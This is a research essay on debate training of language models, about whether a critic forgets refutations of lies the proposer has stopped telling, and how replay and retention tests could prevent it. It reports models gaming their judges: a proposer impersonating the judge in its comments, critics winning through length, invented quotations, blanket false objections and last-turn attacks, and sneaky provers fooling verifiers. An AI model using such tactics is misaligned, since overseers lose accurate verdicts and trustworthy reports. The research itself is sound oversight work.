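A defender can often give the same kind of answer to many different attacks. Liu and colleagues use this fact to prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of their game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, as measured by their reward model. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero on any prompt, so a defender at equilibrium can never score below zero, because it could always switch to refusing. As in debate, training may never reach that equilibrium.

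A critic has no reply that works in every debate. If it objects to every answer in the same general terms, a competent judge will learn nothing from the objection and will ignore it. The reply that beats the cancelling trick doesn't help against a misquoted source or a false count of primes. Practice against current lies may therefore do less to maintain old refutations than practice against current attacks does to maintain refusals. If so, forgetting could be worse in debate than in safety training. The DACE run without replay adds to this concern, because some old attacks still worked there despite a general habit of refusing.

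Debate might also cause less forgetting than attacker-defender training. A defender has to refuse harmful prompts while answering harmless ones that look similar, so training it to be more helpful can directly weaken its resistance to attacks. By contrast, the reward in Kenton and colleagues' design never trains the critic to hold back an objection that would succeed.

Partial forgetting would probably do more damage in debate, because the judge needs a specific objection. A defender that retains only a vague sense that a prompt is suspicious can still refuse it and win, but a critic that is only vaguely aware that x = 2 is wrong will lose to the cancelling trick.

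## Evidence from debate training runs

Few teams have trained language models to debate, and none set out to measure forgetting. But their runs show whether false answers disappear during training and what a critic learns while real errors remain.

### A critic trained on hard mathematics

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to the debate loop, because the proposer chose its own answers and both players kept learning. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone.

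| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, the judge-only figure pools three runs, and the last row comes from a single run.

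The results after the peak are more relevant to vanishing lies. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments posing as the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training did not discourage the trick because no critic refuted it. With a critic, the proposer did not use these tricks late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. It is unclear whether early proposers in the debate runs tried the impersonation and lost, or never tried it.

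Lies disappeared more clearly in another experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who prompted the proposer to give wrong final answers. At first it obeyed, making unexplained leaps and sometimes revealing that it was supposed to be wrong. By late in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, with peak accuracy similar to a normally prompted proposer's. So it stopped giving deliberately false answers because they earned less reward, as the debate loop requires. But it also stopped when trained without a critic, which suggests that the judge could reject many of those answers without a critic's help. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the critic from late in training could still refute them.

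They also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts agreed with the truth. This agreement declined steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one. It would probably have fallen if the critic could no longer catch errors the proposer was still making, so this is reasonable evidence that the critic kept the refutations it was using. The measure doesn't cover errors the proposer had stopped making.

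This was a mild test, however. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong at the peak, so the critic always had errors to practise on. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two players stable, and smaller updates tend to cause less forgetting. A harder test would need a class of problems that the proposer had answered correctly almost every time for most of training.

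### How the critic learned to win

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics that exceeded them, which kept the game balanced. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains the players. However, a subtle refutation may not fit into 100 words.

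This suggests that a critic could forget a refutation even while the proposer is still using the lie. If the critic can beat every answer by writing at length, it doesn't need to find the division by zero in the cancelling trick. It would get no practice at that specific reply, even though its win rate would look excellent.

Under the word limits, the critic mostly settled on two kinds of objection. It pointed to skipped or unjustified steps, which often convinced the judge, and it quibbled about ambiguous wording, which won some votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did, even when their prompt told them to confirm correct solutions.

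Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then behaved worse, relying mainly on bluffs such as made-up quotations from the proposer's solution. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The critic was therefore practising a very narrow set of refutations, but it is unknown whether it had lost the others or just stopped using them.

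Critics also learned to spot errors more easily than they learned to convince a judge of them. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, on solutions from a frozen proposer. With a reward based on the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. When the reward instead depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A drop in a critic's win rate against an old lie would therefore be weak evidence that the critic no longer recognised the lie.

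### What the cross-play test could detect

Kenton and colleagues ran a cross-play test on the debate run with a 100-word limit, matching each checkpoint of one player with the other player's checkpoints from the same moment, 5% of training earlier and 5% later. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After that, neither player improved consistently, win rates were fairly stable, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

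This is decent evidence against large, fast swings like those Nolfi and Floreano saw in their robots. If the critic had kept switching strategies within a tenth of the run, some neighbouring checkpoints should have done noticeably better or worse against each other.

The test could miss a slow cycle, however. If a full cycle took 60% of training, neighbouring checkpoints would be only a twelfth of a cycle apart, and the difference between them might be too small to notice. Even a noticeable difference could be mistaken for steady progress, as in the disc game, where each new player beats the one just before it while the learner moves in a circle. Accuracy also rose during the first 40% of this run, so most of the progress in that period was presumably real.

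A forgotten refutation would be even harder to detect. Suppose the proposer gave up the cancelling trick 20% of the way through training. In the cross-play test, the critic from the 80% mark meets proposers from the 75%, 80% and 85% marks, and none of them uses the trick. The critic could have completely forgotten its reply without losing any of these debates. The gap would show only against a proposer from the first fifth of training. With 20 checkpoints spaced 5% apart, the test would cover 58 of the 400 possible pairings and leave out all the distant ones. Even a full grid of win rates could miss the loss if the early proposer had used the trick on only a few problems.

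### False objections on easier problems

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker of two judges, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers.

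The judge's verdicts got worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, whether or not it contained an error. In a version with more turns, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from one random seed, so the exact curves are weak evidence, but the transcripts leave little doubt about the critic's behavior.

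Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gained when the judge rejected the answer, earned nothing for being honest, and spoke last. They expected other models and questions to produce much the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the data instead. The starting model could already solve and judge most of these problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens.

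A shortage of real errors might also have contributed. If a proposer is right 95% of the time, the critic can win 19 out of 20 debates only by raising a false objection. At the peak in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, that share was about three out of four. The critic would therefore get far more practice at making objections that fit any solution than at finding specific mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the preliminary runs without word limits are evidence against it being the full explanation, because the critic came to dominate those runs even though real errors were common. A direct test would keep the rules and models the same, vary the share of wrong solutions the critic sees, and check whether it makes fewer false objections when errors are more common.

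Either way, a critic like this could make old lies more attractive. When false objections defeat honest answers more often (a lower h in the model above), a lie doesn't have to succeed as often to be worth telling. But lying helps the proposer only if the lie survives the critic's all-purpose attack more often than an honest answer does, and a harsh critic that beats everything may leave little difference between the two.

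### Whether the critic needs training

Freezing a critic is the simplest way to stop it from forgetting, but it also stops it from learning. If the critic can't counter the cancelling trick at the start, the trick will work throughout training, so the proposer has the whole run to find it.

The research group Arcadia Alignment looked at what training the critic adds, in a 2026 experiment that imitated training without changing any weights. On 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, the debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, which draws n solutions at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If rank 50 is the best solution in the pool, the chance of selecting the solution with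 rank r is:

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

When n is 10, this picks the best solution about 18% of the time and one of the top ten about 89% of the time. Selection for the critic works the same way but favours the critiques that leave a solution with the lowest score. A larger n stands for more training.

Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate than selecting on the judge's opinion alone. Strengthening the critic by selecting from ten critiques, instead of using them unselected, made almost no further difference on average. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive because stronger selection relies on fewer critiques, and the noisier estimates could hide a small gain.

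The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did help, because they gave a concrete input on which the program failed, while weaker critiques attempted this but contained calculation errors. On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them made the result worse. So specific refutations helped considerably where the model could produce them.

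Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, because in preliminary runs using a frozen critic worked about as well as using no critic, or worse. They mention these runs only briefly, so their evidence is also limited.

The results likely disagree in part because the critic was under different amounts of pressure. Best-of-N treats each question separately and can only choose among outputs the model already produces. In reinforcement learning, a phrase that fools a frozen critic on one problem can spread to all the others. Kenton and colleagues found that exploiting a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, and the same may be true of exploiting a critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned to beat the fixed one.

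The gap between critic and judge may matter too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested untrained critics on programming and logic tasks, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

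Their condition fits both sides of the dispute fairly well. In Arcadia Alignment's main experiment, the critic was probably a much better checker than the judge, which was a smaller model giving one-word verdicts. Kenton and colleagues' model began slightly below their judge at solving the problems, so an untrained critic of that standard might have had nothing useful to add until training improved it. (This is a loose comparison, because Elasky and colleagues looked at how well models check answers, and found that a judge's general ability did not predict where debate would help.)

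A more mundane difference is that Arcadia Alignment averaged its baseline critic over 50 critiques of each solution, whereas Kenton and colleagues' debate training drew only one critique per attempt, which is noisier. In a follow-up analysis of the Arcadia Alignment experiment, averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while picking out the most damaging ones had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A frozen critic might therefore look better if it wrote several critiques of each solution.

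Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, provide evidence from actual training, though in a different game from debate. Their critic names a specific test it expects the other model's output to fail, such as an input for a program, and is rewarded if the output does fail. They report that critics trained this way were more effective than fixed ones. But in *RLAC* an external validator checks the critic's claim, so a false objection earns no reward, however persuasive it sounds. A debate judge can be persuaded by a false objection, so training a debate critic can improve its bluffing as well as its refutations.

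Long training runs probably need a critic that learns. Arcadia Alignment's result is more carefully documented, but its method leaves out the slow search for weaknesses that would make a fixed critic fail. If the critic does have to learn, freezing it is not an easy solution to forgetting.

### Earlier runs with false answers always present

Two 2024 projects assigned some models to defend false answers, so lies could never disappear from training entirely. They still provide useful evidence about testing models against older versions and retraining them on old lies.

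Arnesen and colleagues ran a tournament in which every checkpoint from the final round of training debated every other one. Debaters swapped sides on each question so that neither benefited from having the easier answer. Based on their ratings, the starting model would be expected to win 31% of debates against an average opponent, and the fully trained model 67%. The trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the starting model, so it shows no sign of having become vulnerable to its oldest opponent. The tournament also covered a wider range of checkpoints than the 5% steps of Kenton and colleagues. However, the ratings rank models on a single scale of strength, which can't represent a cycle, and the training data included the first round's speeches throughout.

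Refutation also seems to have mattered little in these debates. The judge was right 77% of the time after reading a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers by models that never saw each other's arguments. Verdicts were equally accurate when each debater had only one turn and could not reply. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training, but the authors attributed debate's advantage mainly to the judge seeing good evidence for both sides. The debaters could have forgotten how to refute many arguments without much effect on judge accuracy.

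In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems. In half of its attempts, the prover was "helpful" and had to convince a small verifier with a correct solution, and in the other half it was "sneaky" and had to convince the verifier with an incorrect one. The verifier scored solutions without arguing about them, so it was more like a judge that learns than a critic.

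At the start of each round, Kirchner and colleagues reset the verifier to its original weights and trained it on a mixture of solutions from the initial prover and the provers of previous rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. Because of this reset, later updates couldn't erase an old skill, as they can in a continuously trained critic. The verifier could only fail to relearn the skill, for example if the mixture contained too few examples.

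Kirchner and colleagues then trained new sneaky provers against the verifiers from five rounds and counted the steps each prover needed to fool its verifier. The number generally rose from round to round. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. This is encouraging for training on old lies, but the researchers had adjusted the share of solutions from earlier rounds according to whether robustness increased, which partly explains the increase. They also did not report a comparison without the old solutions.

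Progress was less regular with other rewards. Under one that put more weight on whether the solution matched the assigned role, the number of steps sneaky provers needed to succeed fell from the first round to the third and began to rise again only from the fifth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had come to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A critic trained on stored lies could likewise learn to recognize them by their style.

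### A late critic against lies it once beat

None of these teams tested a late critic on lies that an early critic had beaten. Kenton and colleagues' experiment would suit this test because it has checkpoints of both players, a fixed judge and known correct answers. The researchers could collect false answers from early proposers, including proposers told to be wrong, and keep those that an early critic had beaten and later proposers no longer gave. The best early critic to use might be one from about a quarter of the way through training, since critics before that often conceded and critics after it showed no clear improvement. The final critic would then argue against the same answers before the same judge.

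The earlier critic would have to debate the chosen answers a second time, or the test would exaggerate forgetting. Suppose it beats each of 100 false answers 80% of the time. Choosing the answers it beat in one round of debates would leave about 80. A final critic with the same skill would beat only about 64 of those, so its win rate would seem to have fallen by 20 percentage points, from 100% to 80%.

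Tests of the final critic should also include errors that the proposer never stopped making and that are about as hard to catch as the vanished lies. If the critic has become worse at catching both, the likelier cause is a general change in how it argues, such as relying on all-purpose objections. A decline only on the vanished lies would suggest that the critic lost the skill through lack of practice.

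## How stored lies and past opponents could be used in debate training

If a critic late in training turned out to have forgotten how to refute old lies, developers could reintroduce them. They could store false answers, keep copies of the proposers that gave them, or assign some debaters to defend false answers. Each method has been used in some kind of training, and some have worked, but nobody has tested whether they preserve refutations in a debate critic, so this section is a proposal.

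### Replaying a lie as a fixed opening

The simplest remedy is to save a false answer, show it to the current critic as if the proposer had just given it, and train the critic on its new replies. Kenton and colleagues' training method would need little change. For each problem, it picks one turn of the debate at random and generates the earlier turns once with the current model. It then samples several replies at the chosen turn and updates only on those. A stored solution that cancels x − 3 could replace the generated opening, so the critic would practice against the lie without the proposer being rewarded for it.

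Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that replaying old prompts worked much better than reusing old replies. In the OpenAI Five project, training slowed severely when game data reached the learner more than a few versions late, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A run that used each piece of data about six times seemed to level off below 75 on the team's skill rating, while a normal run reached 150. The run that reused data also had fewer games in progress at once, so its data was less varied. When a stored lie is used as a fixed opening, only the lie is old, and the critic learns from replies it has just written.

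The system should compare each reply to a stored lie only with other replies to the same lie. Yu and colleagues do this in DACE because stored attacks tend to be harder than new ones, so almost any reply to a hard attack would score below the average for the whole batch. In debate, beaten lies would cause the opposite error, because nearly every reply to them wins. Even a vague objection would score above the batch average, and training would reinforce it along with the real refutation.

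A stored lie takes up a page of text, and reusing it avoids generating an opening. Most of the compute goes to sampling the critic's replies and having the judge vote on them.

The main weakness of stored answers is that no proposer is there to defend them. Suppose the critic points out that x = 3 also solves the equation. A live proposer might reply that x = 3 isn't allowed because it makes the divisor zero. This is wrong, since the original equation contains no division, but the judge might accept it. A critic that practises only on stored openings never learns to pre-empt that defence. The current proposer could defend the stored lie, but training should then exclude its turns, because otherwise it would learn to defend a lie it had stopped telling.

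### Drawing past proposers from a pool

A past proposer can respond to new critiques and use the cancelling trick on equations that nobody stored, so a pool of past proposers preserves practice against a way of arguing as well as against particular answers. The evidence from games is better for this remedy than for the others, because the AlphaStar comparison measured performance against past versions with and without a pool.

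Running old language models takes a lot of memory, though. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, and each past proposer in use needs its own copy. When the proposer and critic share weights, as in the runs by Kenton and colleagues, loading past proposers uses up much of the memory that sharing saves.

A pool can also contain a lie that the critic faces too rarely. Suppose 20% of debates use past proposers, drawn evenly from 100 checkpoints, and five of those checkpoints used the cancelling trick, each in 5% of its debates. The trick then appears in 0.05% of all debates, half the rate needed to keep it unprofitable in the worked case above. To raise that rate, developers could have the old proposers answer many questions in advance and start debates only from their false answers. The old model would then have to run only when the debate reached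 its rebuttal.

Favouring recent checkpoints makes old lies even rarer. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trained simulated badminton players, at first drew opponents mainly from recent checkpoints. Performance tended to level off after about 3 million steps. For the next 3 million, it drew most opponents from a broader set of historical checkpoints, with smaller shares for the newest players and hand-written ones. The paper suggests that the players may have overfitted to a narrow recent style. The plateau could have had other causes, but a debate pool with the same bias would give the least practice against the lies that disappeared earliest.

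### Assigning false answers

A developer could instead tell some debaters which false answer to defend. The critic would then always have something false to refute, even on questions the proposer has mastered. An assigned debater also keeps adapting, so it may find arguments that no earlier proposer used. Arnesen and colleagues assigned answers this way but did not test whether it reduced forgetting.

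Telling a proposer to lie is not enough if the reward favours correct answers. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction. They think this took about 20% of the training steps with a weakened judge and no critic. To keep the false answer in the debate, the rules would have to hold the proposer to it. For example, a proposer assigned "x = 2 is the only solution" would lose automatically if it also gave x = 3.

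Such a rule directly rewards successful deception, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. If the debaters share weights, the model that learns to defend false answers is also the one people will later ask for true ones. Some evidence suggests that training won't always remove this behaviour. Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, and it kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge believed them. Keeping the assigned liar in a separate model would contain the problem but use more memory.

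Assigning the debater a false answer also keeps only the answer in training, not the argument for it, so the critic can still forget how to rebut the cancelling trick if the debater argues for x = 2 in some other way.

Stored openings look like the best default, because they bring back a chosen lie with little compute and without rewarding a model for telling it. Past proposers seem most useful for testing and for lies that depend on a good rebuttal. Assigned liars make more sense as a separate source of new lies than as a permanent part of the model's training.

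Some systems also keep complete old transcripts. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) adds each round of self-play to the training data from all earlier rounds, separately for each role. The paper uses this kind of training because generating new multi-turn games for every update is slow. In debate, this method would keep old refutations in the data, but only as earlier critics worded them against the specific answers they faced.

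### Keeping beaten lies in the sample

Replaying mostly the archived lies that still win would give the critic little practice against the ones it usually beats. The AlphaStar rule would weight each lie by (1 − win rate)², where the win rate is the critic's, so a lie that the critic beats half the time would get 2,500 times the weight of one it beats 99% of the time.

Suppose the archive holds 20 lies, and the critic beats 19 of them 99% of the time and the last one 50% of the time. If a tenth of each 512-debate batch goes to replay, the rule replays each of the 19 beaten lies about once every 50 steps. In the worked case, a lie has to appear about once every two steps to remain unprofitable. The rule therefore almost stops practice against the lies the archive was supposed to keep in training.

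The weighting could correct itself if someone kept measuring the win rates. When the critic's success against a beaten lie falls to 50%, the lie's weight should rise 2,500-fold. But a system that relies on the last recorded rate will keep treating the lie as beaten. At one appearance every 50 steps, the lie needs 1,000 steps to appear 20 times, which is longer than the roughly 683 steps an unpractised skill takes to fall from 99% to 50% in the worked case. AlphaStar had separate workers that kept retesting old opponents, and a debate system would need something similar.

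A safer rule is to reserve a minimum share of debates for every kind of lie and allocate the rest by priority. *ShuttleArena* kept a small share for its hand-written opponents, partly to preserve basic play, and Man and colleagues gave every saved attacker some extra chance of selection. If each kind of lie gets 0.1% of debates, 200 steps provide about 100 results per kind, enough to estimate a 95% success rate to within about 4 percentage points. The reserved debates therefore also serve as an ongoing test.

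With GRPO, most of these debates would cause no update while the critic kept winning, but they would still record its results, and updates would resume when it began to lose. Any filter that removes mastered prompts would have to skip the reserved debates, and the archive should not delete a lie just because the critic has beaten it.

The rule depends on sorting lies into sensible kinds. In DACE, the attacker declares one of 120 categories for every attack. Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three training steps, and it agreed with the attacker's declared category 94% to 96% of the time. Debate has no comparable list of categories, and a proposer making an honest mistake can't declare what is wrong with its argument. Sorting lies by the refutation that defeats them may work better. The cancelling trick would then belong with other lies that fail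 when someone substitutes a missing solution, whatever the topic of the question.

### How much replay a developer could afford

In the worked case, the critic keeps a lie unprofitable by refuting it half the time. The table gives the replay shares for larger archives at that refutation rate and at 90%, with and without the one-tenth transfer between lies described earlier. The shares are calculated for a fixed batch size, so stored debates replace live ones.

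| Number of lies | Unrelated lies, unprofitable | Unrelated lies, 90% refuted | One-tenth transfer, unprofitable | One-tenth transfer, 90% refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | impossible | 1% | 9% |

Training could easily include replays of twenty unrelated lies, but replaying a thousand would leave no live debates for the proposer to learn from. Whether replay is feasible therefore depends largely on how well training on one lie transfers to others.

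These percentages come from an invented decay rate. If critics forget ten times more slowly, every figure in the table falls by a factor of ten, and a thousand unrelated lies need 10% of debates. Developers would have to measure forgetting and transfer before choosing a budget.

The developer could do as DACE does and make the batch larger instead of replacing live debates. Yu and colleagues estimate that this requires 50% more responses in the defender's half of training and 25% more overall. In the model, DACE's replay share of one third would keep about 333 unrelated lies unprofitable, but only about 37 if the refutation rate were 90%.

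### Testing whether the critic keeps its refutations

A test for forgetting needs a fixed set of lies that the critic has learned to beat. The developer would save each lie with its question and the critic's checkpoint, then run new debates against that checkpoint to get a fair starting success rate. After more training, the developer would test the same lies against the later critic, with the same judge, and measure forgetting as the average rise in the lies' success rate.

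Suppose 5% of 200 lies succeed against the earlier critic and 20% succeed against the later one. The statistic is then 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. With one debate per lie at each checkpoint and independent results, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The margin of error is much wider if many of the lies are versions of the same trick. If the test uses 20 tricks with ten versions each, and results for versions of the same trick have a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows to about 0.15, as large as the effect. A test of 200 different tricks would be far more informative than one with 200 rewordings of a few.

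An average of 0.15 could also mean that every lie has become somewhat more successful, or that about 30 have gone from always losing to always winning. Repeating the debates would show which has happened. Running ten debates per lie at each checkpoint would take 4,000 debates, about as many as eight training steps in the worked case. The developer should report results for the worst kinds of lie along with the average.

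The stored lies should be used alongside a full cross-play table. With 20 checkpoints of each player, 190 of the 400 pairings match an earlier proposer with a later critic. Running 200 questions for every pairing takes 80,000 debates, about as many as 156 training steps. This takes more compute than retesting stored lies, but it could reveal weaknesses to old arguments that nobody thought to save.

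To find out whether replay helps, the developer also needs a run without it. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint, after the critic has learned the refutations, and have the same total number of debates. At the end, both should be tested on the same stored lies. Using the same lies avoids a problem in the DACE comparison, where each run faced attacks from its own history. The developer should repeat both runs with different random seeds.

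A third run could replay only half the kinds of lie. If the critic also refutes the other half better than the critic in the run without replay does, practice has transferred between kinds. If it can still refute only the replayed half, a large archive will require a lot of replay. The run without replay may show little forgetting, in which case the developer can skip replay.

These results would mean little if the judge were wrong about which answers were false. Suppose the archive stores the answers the judge rejects, and one in ten of them is correct. A tenth of replay would then train the critic to defeat correct answers. In mathematics, an answer checker can prevent this. Elsewhere, experts could verify a smaller set of answers, or the developer could plant known errors in answers that experts had already checked.

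The final scores need an independent check too. Judges from outside its training rated the DACE defender much less safe, although Yu and colleagues found that the methods still ranked in the same order. In debate, someone should also check whether the critic's objection identifies the real error, since the critic could win with an irrelevant complaint. For the cancelling trick, a program could look for x = 3 in the critic's reply.

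### Stale lies, memorised replies and lies nobody has told

Stored lies may become too easy for the critic to catch. An early proposer might have presented the cancelling trick clumsily, while a later one could hide it in the middle of a long solution. A critic that reliably catches the early version might still miss the later one. The developer could ask the current proposer to rewrite old lies more persuasively and use the rewrites only to train the critic. An answer checker or a person would have to confirm that each rewritten answer was still false, because a capable model may correct the error as it rewrites.

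The critic could also memorise a reply to each stored wording, especially if the archive is small. When Kenton and colleagues trained proposers for correct answers on only a fifth of their problems, accuracy rose faster on those problems but was lower on held-out ones. Critics may not behave the same way, but repeating a few hundred lies thousands of times would give them plenty of opportunity to memorise replies. Changing the numbers, wording and surrounding steps would help, as would using the same trick in other equations. Some versions should stay out of training so that the retention test can show whether the critic learned to spot the error or only memorised the text.

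Replay cannot train the critic on lies that nobody has told. To find such lies, the developer can freeze the critic and train a fresh proposer to beat it, much as AlphaStar's main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. The developer could then add any successful lies to the archive. This search may also recover old lies that nobody saved. If it finds no lies, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed some.

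### Training that continues after deployment

Training could also continue while people use the system, as Buhl and colleagues propose for their research agent. The models would retrain at regular intervals with the same reward as before. If a lie reappeared on a new kind of question, the critic could relearn how to refute it from real cases, even if no one had stored the lie.

This may be enough where temporary failures are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between updates. If a bad answer can waste at most one day of work and the model is retrained after every 100 answers, a returning lie can waste at most 100 days of work before the next update. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than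 ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time.

A critic that has forgotten a refutation makes the training objective imperfect, because if the judge accepts the lie, the next update rewards the proposer for telling it. Further training can make the lie more common until the critic happens to find the refutation again, and only then does it start to repair the weakness. The extra updates could also make the critic forget other refutations. Replay and the retention test would therefore have to continue during deployment, and the developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint if an update failed the test.

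For the agent's finished research papers, Buhl and colleagues suggest a stricter check. A separate version of the model trains on questions about the paper until it stops improving, then debates the paper n times. The developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Repetition works well when the critic has only partly forgotten a refutation. If the critic has an independent 50% chance of exposing an error in each debate, the error goes undetected in all ten of ten debates about 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it goes undetected about 60% of the time. If the critic has completely forgotten the refutation, more debates don't help. The training beforehand may matter more than the repetition, because it gives the critic a chance to relearn the refutation before anyone relies on the paper.

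Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails where a few errors could cause great harm, because retraining would come too late. They suggest that the system could generate many candidate actions and apply something like online training to them before it acts. But a critic that has forgotten a refutation could still approve a bad candidate, so in such settings the developer would need to find and repair the weakness before deployment.
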